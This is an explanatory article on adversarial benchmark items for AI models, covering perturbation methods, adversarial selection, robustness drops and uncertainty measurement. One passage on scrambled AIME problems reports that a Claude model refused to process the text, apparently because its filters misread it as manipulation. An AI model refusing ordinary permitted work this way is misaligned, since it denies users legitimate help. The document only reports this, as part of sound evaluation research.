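# Adversarial test cases in AI benchmarks: building them, scoring robustness, analysing errors and measuring uncertainty

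## What adversarial test questions add to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, made up of questions or tasks called items. Each item has a reference answer, and these answers together form the answer key. A grader, which may be an exact-match program, a person or another AI model, compares the model's outputs with the key. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right, and it is usually the figure developers quote when they release a model. An adversarial item is one that somebody built or selected because it is likely to make a model fail. Researchers add such items because accuracy on ordinary items leaves out much about how a model performs.

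GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of short grade-school mathematics word problems. The grader looks for an exact match with the key, and the benchmark's makers present the score as evidence of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and used GSM8K as their worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but want more argument for treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K is an academic benchmark, which here means one published by researchers. The term also covers exam-style benchmarks, including those that take their questions from medical or legal exams.

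### What the average leaves out

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes an image classifier that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. The classifier had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, because most of the positive training images contained one. Performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so such a classifier works best on patients who don't need it, and this problem could not be seen from the original accuracy figure.

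Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time. Suppose two models each average 70% on 100 items over five runs. The first gets the same 70 items right in every run. The second has a 70% chance of success on each item in each run, so it gets only about 17 items right in all five runs (0.7 to the fifth power is 0.168). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that a user can plan around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not around failures that change from run to run. Current models still have this problem even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the top five models scored 96 to 98% on single tries but 85.8% on average when every try and every variant had to succeed.

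Small changes of wording can have the same effect as a rerun. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, therefore distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under minor variations. Ordinary test items catch poor performance well enough, but an evaluator has to ask the question again in another form to find instability.

Models also differ in whether they warn that an answer may be wrong. If two models are equally accurate, one that flags its doubtful answers is much more useful than one that sounds sure of everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. On GAIA, a benchmark of web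 browsing and file handling, recent models were no better than older ones at giving their successes higher ratings than their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

### The 2017 reading-comprehension test

The founding example of an adversarial test for language systems comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017). Jia and Liang suspected that reading comprehension systems were mostly matching keywords. They started from SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer appears word for word in the paragraph. SQuAD's main score is F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer shares words with the reference answer. The best system at the time scored 84.7 out of 100 and people scored 91.2, so the task looked close to solved.

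Researchers in image recognition already tested for fragility by changing pixels too slightly for a person to see, which flipped the classifier's answer. Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, because a single new word can alter what a sentence means. Jia and Liang left the question and the original paragraph alone and added one sentence to the end. In one example, the paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The correct answer is still Elway, but the system under test changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

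A program wrote the first draft of each distracting sentence. It replaced words in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so that the new sentence would resemble the question without answering it. It then picked a fake answer of the right type and used about 50 grammatical rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Five crowdworkers each corrected the statement's grammar, and three more removed versions that were still ungrammatical or that contradicted the true answer. This left up to five usable sentences per question. The procedure tested them all on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

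Across sixteen published models and 1,000 questions, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Evaluators call this 39-point difference a robustness drop, meaning the score on the original items minus the score on the altered ones. Every model's score fell, including those of the twelve models that Jia and Liang had not used while developing the method. When they added one approved sentence at random, without testing the alternatives on the model, the average still fell to 46.6. In a harsher variant, they searched for any ten-word string, grammatical or not, that would make the model answer incorrectly, and the average for four models fell to 6.7.

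A fall like this is interesting only if people do not show it too. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a randomly chosen distractor and to 79.5 with the worst of up to five. The second drop is less alarming than it looks, because each version of a question went to three people and one careless group was enough to fail the question. People's wrong answers also came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, against 96.6% for the models. Jia and Liang checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one added sentence that a reader could take as a genuine answer. These results are very strong evidence that the distractors caused the models' failures.

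Jia and Liang's last experiment gives a reason to doubt a developer's report that a weakness is fixed. They retrained one model on paragraphs with distractors, and its score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then used different fake answers and moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the start. On this new test the retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a model trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the original fake answers.

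These systems were built only to copy a phrase out of a paragraph, so their scores don't predict how a language model of 2026 handles a distractor. The method remains much more relevant than the scores. Evaluators now call a controlled change to an existing item a perturbation. A perturbation is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, as it did here. The main alternative is adversarial selection, in which evaluators collect many candidate items and keep those that one or more chosen models get wrong.

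### Three aims for a benchmark

People run benchmarks to estimate ordinary performance, to diagnose a specific weakness, or to find out how badly a model can behave. The 2017 experiment has figures for each purpose. The 75.4 estimates how the models did on ordinary SQuAD questions. Comparing it with the 46.6 diagnoses a weakness, because the only change was an added sentence with overlapping words. The 36.4 and the 6.7 are worst-case figures, which depend on how hard the experimenters searched as well as on the models, since a longer search can only lower them.

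A score designed for one purpose misleads when it is read as if it served another. The score of 36.4 on doctored paragraphs does not estimate everyday reliability, because people browsing Wikipedia do not meet paragraphs altered to defeat their software. The score of 75.4 on the original paragraphs, in turn, gives no assurance about performance once someone starts altering them. Distractors lower human scores by 3.4 points in the fairer comparison, so the human score of 79.5 would exaggerate how often they fool people if it were taken as a diagnosis. A low score on Humanity's Last Exam does not show how often models err on expert questions in general, because its makers screened out questions that leading models could answer.

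Which aim matters depends on how the system will be used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a fine assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when running alone. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that puts the choice of objective first. The agency also concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

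Adversarial questions do not solve the older problems with benchmarks either. Many benchmarks do not clearly measure what their makers say they measure, and Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence on whether they did. Test questions leak into training data. Developers also optimise for whatever the field scores, which Eriksson and colleagues discuss under Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The retrained model of 2017 is a small example of this, and it shows that an adversarial test can stop being a good measure too.

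The computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees with most of these criticisms. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that benchmarking is fundamentally broken but fixable. Yet he also defends benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, because the ranking of image classifiers held up remarkably well from one dataset to another, though their absolute scores did not. He warns that this stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models. If absolute scores do not carry over well between datasets, there is little reason to expect robustness drops to carry over better, so a 39-point fall on one dataset is weak evidence of how far scores will fall on another.

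### Uncertainty about the score and uncertainty about an answer

In this field, "uncertainty" can mean two things. One is the evaluator's uncertainty about the score. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different score. So would another run, since language models often give different answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population has wider error bars, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

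Two sets of questions with the same average score can also differ in how much results vary between questions and between runs. NIST gives the example of two sets of tasks on each of which a group of models scored roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, the other of logical arguments that the model must call valid or invalid. Across repeated runs, the models were more consistent on a given table problem than on a given logic problem, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems.

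The other kind of uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about a single answer. Evaluators commonly measure it by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if it is too high or too low overall. Abstention means declining to answer or passing the question to someone else.

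A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated. If it states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence cannot help identify the errors. If it states 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, it discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every answer it gives with 95% confidence is wrong. Adding more items to the benchmark narrows the error bars on the score but does not make the model's confidence more accurate.

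### The order of the work

An evaluator first builds the adversarial items, by perturbation or by selection, for one of the three aims. The evaluator then checks them, because the items that defeat a model will include some with an item defect, meaning a fault in the question or the answer key. These defects distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks, calibration was noticeably better without them. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it has solved the task and correctly reported high confidence.

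Next, the evaluator scores the answers and reports error bars, which most published benchmarks still lack. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in just 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The evaluator then sorts the wrong answers by type and looks for their causes, to learn whether the failures come from the weakness under study or from something incidental, such as the required answer format. The next step is to check whether the model's confidence was lower on the answers it got wrong. If it was, confidence can help determine when the model should not answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that use confidence to trigger abstention or to hand a case to someone else. Finally, the evaluator decides which answers to accept and at what level of confidence to withhold the rest.

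## Making test cases by altering existing questions

Before altering a question, an evaluator has to decide whether the correct answer should stay the same, change in a way the evaluator can work out, or become "this cannot be answered". A GSM8K problem used as a worked example in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate all three options. In the problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 of her friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many did she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

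If the evaluator renames Natalia, the answer should still be 72. If the evaluator changes 48 to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many", as Barker and colleagues did, the answer should become 30 + 6 = 36. If the evaluator deletes the 48, so that Natalia sold clips to "some of her friends", the problem has no answer and the model's output should state this. A model that has memorised the original and always outputs 72 passes the first test and fails the other two, so a test set containing only answer-preserving changes would not detect the memorisation.

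### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering. CheckList has three types of test. In a minimum functionality test, the evaluator writes simple new questions that target one skill, such as handling negation. In an invariance test, the evaluator changes an irrelevant detail of a question and expects the same output. In a directional expectation test, the evaluator makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, because the evaluator only compares the outputs before and after the change.

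Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Changing a place name in tweets to airlines changed the Google service's classification in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. All three services failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The services had many users, and ordinary accuracy scores had revealed little about these basic faults.

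*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) focuses on small edits that change the answer. A contrast set is a group of these near-copies around one original question. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs facing each other. Replacing "dogs" with "cats", or "two" with "three", makes the sentence false.

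The edits are small because datasets contain accidental patterns that a model can exploit to score well. In DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires some arithmetic, 2 is the most common answer to "how many" questions, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph. A small edit leaves most of the wording in place but changes the correct answer, so a model that relies on such a pattern answers incorrectly.

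Gardner and colleagues had experts edit questions from ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on the edited questions in every dataset. The largest fall was on DROP, from 79.9 to 54.2. They also reported consistency, the share of contrast sets (an original question and its edited versions) in which a model gets every question right. On DROP it was 39.0%. Consistency is a strict measure because one wrong answer fails the whole set, and it gets stricter as sets get larger, so it is best used to compare models on the same sets.

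The edited questions were not much harder for people. On four of the datasets, team members who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. Editing was also fairly quick. On most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because doing so biases the test towards that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal only failure, since a model that passes might still fail on an edit that nobody wrote.

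### Families of alteration

Evaluators have since tried many other kinds of change. The table applies the main families to the clips problem.

| Family | The clips problem after the change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | Natalia sold clpis to 48 of herfriends in April... | 72 |
| Paraphrase | In April, 48 friends each bought a clip from Natalia, and in May she sold half that number... | 72 |
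| Syntax | In April, clips were sold by Natalia to 48 of her friends... | 72 |
| Negation | ...and in May she did not sell any | 48 |
| Irrelevant information | ...five of the April clips were slightly smaller than the others... | 72 |
| New numbers | ...30 friends in April and a fifth as many clips in May | 36 |
| Changed domain | A pump moved 48 litres in the first hour and half as much in the second... | 72 |
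| Expert edit | ...48 in April and 50% fewer in May | 72 |

An expert edit relies on knowledge of the subject, such as a convention or an assumption that the original leaves unstated. In this simple case, the solver has to know that "50% fewer" means half as many. Nearly all of these families of edits can change the answer by accident. Barker and colleagues give the example of replacing "half as many" with "5 clips" when the new formula requires "a fifth as many". The edited sentence reads well, but the recomputed answer doesn't match it.

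Test cases can also alter the working instead of the question. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. When those steps included a false equation, small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy and larger models lost much less. Redundant steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even for the smallest models. These results matter mainly where one system passes its reasoning to another.

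### Which alterations hurt

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison across families, applying up to 17 kinds of alteration to six tasks. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions and people checked them. The score is the share of questions on which a model's result changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *FLUKE* counts improvements as instability because a model that succeeds only after a rewording still depends on the wording.

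The next table gives averages over five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on two of the tasks, GSM8K and IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use 2 bullet points".

| Alteration | GSM8K: results changed (%) | IFEval: results changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Singaporean English dialect | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Casual style | 4.0 | 11.0 |
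| Active to passive voice | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Capitalisation | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Punctuation | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Spelling | 0.8 | 5.8 |

Negation was clearly the most damaging change on both tasks. On GSM8K, some negations changed the correct answer, and the models often answered as though the premise were unchanged. Spelling mistakes barely mattered on GSM8K. Across all six tasks, natural rewording did more damage on average than typos and other corruption of the text.

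However, the ranking depends heavily on the task. Negation had only a modest effect on named entity recognition, in which a model labels the people, places and organisations in a text. Replacing names with ones from less-represented regions had a larger effect, changing 25.8% of results, often for the better. In the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to, switching from active to passive voice changed 26.2% of results. An evaluator who tests only typos, or only negation, could easily conclude that a fragile model is robust.

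Using a larger model only partly solves the problem. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K and found that average instability was 10.8% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 4.2% in the 70-billion version and 5.5% in the 405-billion version. Instability under negation was 22% in the smallest model and still 18% in the largest. Telling GPT-5 exactly what kind of alteration to expect did not consistently help.

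Each test has only about 100 questions, so one percentage point is roughly one question. The order of the lower rows in the table therefore means little. Ordinary variation between runs would also add to these scores, so a score of 1 or 2% may not reflect the alteration at all. The figures for negation are too large to be explained by such variation.

### New numbers in a template

Writing alterations one at a time is slow, but a template lets an evaluator produce thousands from a single question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this method well known.

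1. Take a question and mark its names and numbers as variables.
2. Give each number a range close to its original value, and write down the conditions that keep the problem sensible. A common one is divisibility, so that the answer is a whole number.
3. Express the answer in terms of the same variables, and check that the original values meet the conditions and reproduce the original answer.
4. Draw new values, insert them into the question and compute the new answer.
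5. Read a sample by hand. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten versions per template, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each question, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. It tested 25 models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models did best. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original questions and averaged 94.9% on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and its best and worst scores on the 50 tests were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers.

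Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the questions. For example, they added an extra price band to a problem about the price of a phone call, and then a discount. With two such additions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. But the additions make the questions harder, so a lower score isn't strictly a drop in robustness.

The variant that adds irrelevant information is a much better test of robustness. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models, including o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary new versions to 63.1% on this variant, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing some of the models eight solved versions of the same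 question, without the irrelevant remark, generally did not restore their accuracy.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. That was a strong claim even about 2024 models, and critics questioned the evidence for it.

### Noise, larger numbers and the replies

In 2025, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the statistical test used by Mirzadeh and colleagues. The test checked whether the 50 scores on new versions differed from the score on the originals, which it treated as exact. The original score has its own margin of error because it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88%, for example, is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which is as large as its drop. Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for error in both the original and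 new scores.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to the main focus of their work, but they conceded that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

The spread in scores across the 50 tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any solver that makes occasional mistakes will do better on some tests than on others, whether or not it reasons. Gemma2-9B, a Google model, averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If each test's 100 answers were independent draws, each with a 79.1% probability of being right, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

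The objection is convincing for the small drops on ordinary new versions, but it does not explain the results with irrelevant information, where GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, far outside the margin of error. However, some of the added remarks are arguably relevant, which weakens those results. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items, and a person might do the same. Testing people on these questions, as Jia and Liang did with theirs in 2017, would show how common that reading is.

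Another objection is that the new numbers may be harder to calculate with. Barker and colleagues cite evidence that much of models' fragility to changed numbers comes from arithmetic errors, especially as the numbers grow. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this: their templates produced somewhat more three-digit answers than the original questions, but two of the models they checked added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Models also scored much lower on the longer questions than on the ordinary versions, even though the answers were of similar size. Larger numbers therefore probably explain little of the drop, although the extra steps in the longer questions gave models more chances to make mistakes.

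Barker and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid large numbers. They also automated the creation of templates. A language model extracts a formula from the question, and a program accepts the formula only if it reproduces the original answer. The language model then proposes new values and lists the phrases to replace, and the program makes the replacements and recomputes the answer. After a strict audit, 732 altered GSM8K questions remained from 1,885 originals.

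The reported drops on GSM8K were 12.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25.8 for Gemma4. The last two are overstated because Barker and colleagues measured every model's drop from 100%, which was GPT-OSS's score on the original versions of the altered questions. Gemma4 answered only 1,627 of the full 2,000 originals correctly, so it got at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS answered correctly. If the 732 questions used in the test are typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's real drop, from at most 86% to 74.2%, is about 12 points at most. A similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives about 7.

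Even the GPT-OSS figure may be slightly high, because a model that answers a question correctly once may not do so again. The audit was also automatic, so some faulty questions may remain. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more regular problems, no model's reported drop exceeded 3.4 points. Changing only the numbers seems to have little effect on performance when the problem is simple.

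### Harder problems and scrambled text

The best models of 2024 already scored about 95% on GSM8K, and later evaluators have turned to harder mathematics. MATH-Perturb, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), makes controlled changes to competition problems. Its hard edits change a problem so that the original solution method no longer works. They reveal when a model recognises the problem and applies the familiar method anyway. But the edited problem may also be harder, so brittleness alone may not explain a lower score. An evaluator needs a human score, or fresh problems of similar difficulty, to separate these effects.

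*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the mathematics unchanged. It applies 13 transformations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US invitational mathematics exam. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others write the text along a winding path through a grid, or interleave it with a second problem. The prompt explains the rule or includes the necessary definitions for every transformation except one, which inserts double negations. A program can reverse each transformation and recover the original problem exactly, so the correct answer is certain to be the same.

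Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the leading closed models. Models with downloadable weights did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular transformations. Claude 4.6 Opus dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attempt at manipulation. Evaluators should report refusals separately, because they are failures for the user but give no evidence about mathematical ability.

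It is less clear that the open models failed because of poor reasoning. To solve a scrambled problem, a model must first unscramble it, and language models read text in chunks of several characters, which makes it harder to work with single letters. All the models handled word substitutions relatively well. On the same AIME 2024 problems, even Gemini scored 99% when the winding text ran horizontally but 65% when it ran vertically, which looks more like trouble with decoding than with mathematics.

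Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without scrambling. They put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last one. The open models still lost accuracy as the number of earlier problems grew. This result is better evidence of a weakness in sustained reasoning.

Expert edits have sharply lowered models' accuracy on individual problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict, partly from a model's internal workings, whether it will still solve a problem after the problem is altered. Mathematicians wrote templates for olympiad-level problems, along with edits that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions but keep the answer the same. On one problem, such edits cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 70% to 20%. On another, an edit that made the problem unanswerable cut Qwen3.5's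 accuracy from 100% to 10%, because the model rarely detected that a solution no longer existed. On a third, rephrasing alone cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%.

Štefánik and colleagues present these results as examples of what their templates can do, so readers shouldn't treat them as averages. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from seven successes to two is some evidence of a real effect but could still be chance, particularly when someone has picked the example because the fall was large. The examples show that a skilled editor can find weak points in strong models, but not how common those weak points are.

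### Memorised questions and brittle reasoning

A drop in score on altered questions can have two causes. The model may have memorised the answer to the original question in training, in which case the original score was too high and the remedy is a new test. Or it may have properly solved the original using a method that fails when the question changes slightly, and then the remedy is a better model.

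One sign that a model has memorised the original questions is that it scores well above its scores on the variants, which should be similar to one another. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical set of variants, and they suggest contamination of the training data as a possible reason. But the 21 results are not independent evidence, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would score higher on them.

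The type of alteration that causes errors can also suggest whether a model is relying on memory. Such a model should still answer correctly when Natalia is renamed, because the remembered answer of 72 is still right, but fail when her numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind, but new numbers also mean new arithmetic, so the comparison does not settle whether memory is the cause.

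Wrong answers are often more informative than the scores, and evaluators who keep only the scores lose this information. A model that answers 72 to the version with 30 friends has probably recalled the original or overlooked the change. A model that subtracts five small kiwis gives a number that appears in no answer key, so memory of the answer cannot explain the error.

Questions that no model can have seen give the cleanest test of whether a failure comes from memorisation or brittleness. The AIMO organisers guarantee that half of their problems have never appeared on the internet. If a model solves an unpublished problem but fails on an equally difficult variant, it cannot have memorised the original answer. The cause must be either brittleness or a subtler kind of memorisation, in which the model has learned a standard method for that type of problem and applies it where it does not fit.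 MATH-Perturb's hard edits are meant to expose this misuse of learned methods. If accuracy drops only on variants of published problems, memorisation of the answers is the likelier explanation.

### Searching for the worst alteration

Most of the evaluators above chose their alterations without considering the model under test. Evaluators can instead search for the change that most harms a particular model's performance. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for image classifiers, because it is easy to define which changes to a picture are allowed.

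Each pixel has colour values from 0 to 255. A common rule is that no value may change by more than 8, an example given in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A person would still see the same object, so the correct label stays the same. Within that limit, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, changes all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Rando and colleagues note that such automated searches outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases.

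The score is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better search might have caused more errors. A fixed attack overstates robustness because a developer can build a defence that blocks one method of search, for instance by making the calculated directions useless, while damaging changes still exist within the allowed limit. Jia and Liang's retrained model had the same problem. It learned to resist one type of distractor but failed when the distractor appeared in a different place.

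AutoAttack, a package that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, makes it harder to test a defence with a weak attack by accident. It runs four attacks, one of which does not use gradients, and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so developers cannot choose a weak attack for their own defence. But because AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, they can all miss a weakness in a particular defence. The strongest evaluations therefore add an adaptive attack, which somebody designs after studying that defence.

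Progress has been slow even under these favourable conditions. Rando and colleagues consider robustness to small pixel changes largely unsolved after a decade of research, and say that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

They argue that the same work is harder still for language models. Text has no natural equivalent of the limit of 8, because an evaluator cannot tell from the number of changed characters whether the answer still holds. Words are also discrete, so an attacker cannot move one word slightly towards another the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter, and the calculated directions are a much poorer guide. There are far too many possible rewordings to try them all, and as of 2025 people still found worse cases than automated searches did.

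Open-ended answers add another difficulty, because someone has to judge whether each one is a failure, and the AI models that often do this make mistakes. Benchmarks with a fixed answer key mostly avoid this problem, but someone still has to confirm that each altered question keeps its meaning, which takes a lot of work when a search generates thousands of candidates. Many leading models are also available only as online services, which their developers update without notice. If an alteration stops causing failures after a few months, an outside evaluator often can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the developer has fixed only that case.

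## Making test cases by choosing questions that models fail

Adversarial selection keeps the candidate questions that a chosen set of models, called filter models, get wrong. Unlike altering questions, it doesn't require the evaluator to guess in advance what might make a model fail, so it can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. But the filter models' low scores on the finished test are partly a result of the selection, and the remaining questions may no longer resemble the original task.

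People can write new candidate questions until a model fails one, or an algorithm can take an existing dataset and discard the questions that are easy for models.

### Writing until the model fails

Adversarial NLI, a dataset that Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020, is the standard example of people writing test cases to make a model fail. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two short texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The shop closes at six on Sundays" contradicts "You can buy milk there at seven on Sunday evening". With three possible labels, random guessing is right about a third of the time.

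The procedure runs in rounds.

1. A crowdworker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement for which that label is correct.
2. A trained model labels the passage and statement, and the worker immediately sees its answer.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again. If it is wrong, the pair becomes a candidate for the dataset. Workers have an incentive to get this far.
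4. When the round ends, the organisers train a new model on everything collected so far, and the next round starts against that model.

Adversarial NLI had three rounds, with BERT-Large as the filter model in the first and RoBERTa-Large, a stronger related model, in the other two. The organisers retrained the filter model from scratch each time on two ordinary inference datasets plus the adversarial examples collected so far, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

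Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, later tested a range of models on these examples after training them only on the ordinary datasets. About half the models scored no better than guessing on round one, and nearly all scored no better than guessing on rounds two and three, except the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa. On those two rounds, RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below the one-third expected from guessing, so difficulty alone can't explain its score. The examples in those rounds are ones that another copy of RoBERTa-Large had labelled wrongly, and a separately trained copy tended to repeat the same mistakes.

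In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues turned the procedure into a platform, Dynabench, where people could keep writing questions meant to make models fail. The benchmark therefore has no final version, and its questions can get harder as models improve.

Developers also train on such questions, with mixed results. In a large randomised study of question answering from 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues assigned some writers to work against a model and others to write without one. According to Phang and colleagues' summary, training on the adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial datasets but worsened it on questions from unfamiliar sources. Eric Wallace and colleagues found in the same year that models did improve when the training data came from many successive rounds. Data from only a few rounds may teach a model mostly about the previous model's weaknesses. A higher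 adversarial score after adversarial training does not by itself show general improvement, as Jia and Liang's retrained model had also demonstrated in 2017.

### An algorithm that discards easy questions

Paying people to write questions that a model fails is expensive. AFLite, an algorithm that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from an existing dataset instead.

1. A language model, lightly trained on separate examples of the task, converts each question into a list of numbers that summarises it.
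2. The algorithm splits the questions at random into two parts. It trains a simple classifier on one part to predict the answers from the numbers, and tests the classifier on the other part. It does this for many random splits.
3. Each question gets a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. The algorithm removes the most predictable questions, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
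5. It repeats the process on the remaining questions until a round removes fewer than the permitted number or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

If 36 of the 40 classifiers tested on a question predict its answer, the question scores 0.9 and is removed under a threshold of 0.75. The classifiers are deliberately simple, so if one of them can predict the answer from the summary, the question is probably easy for the language model that produced the summary, or contains a give-away. In an inference dataset, for example, nearly all statements containing the word "nobody" might have the label "contradiction".

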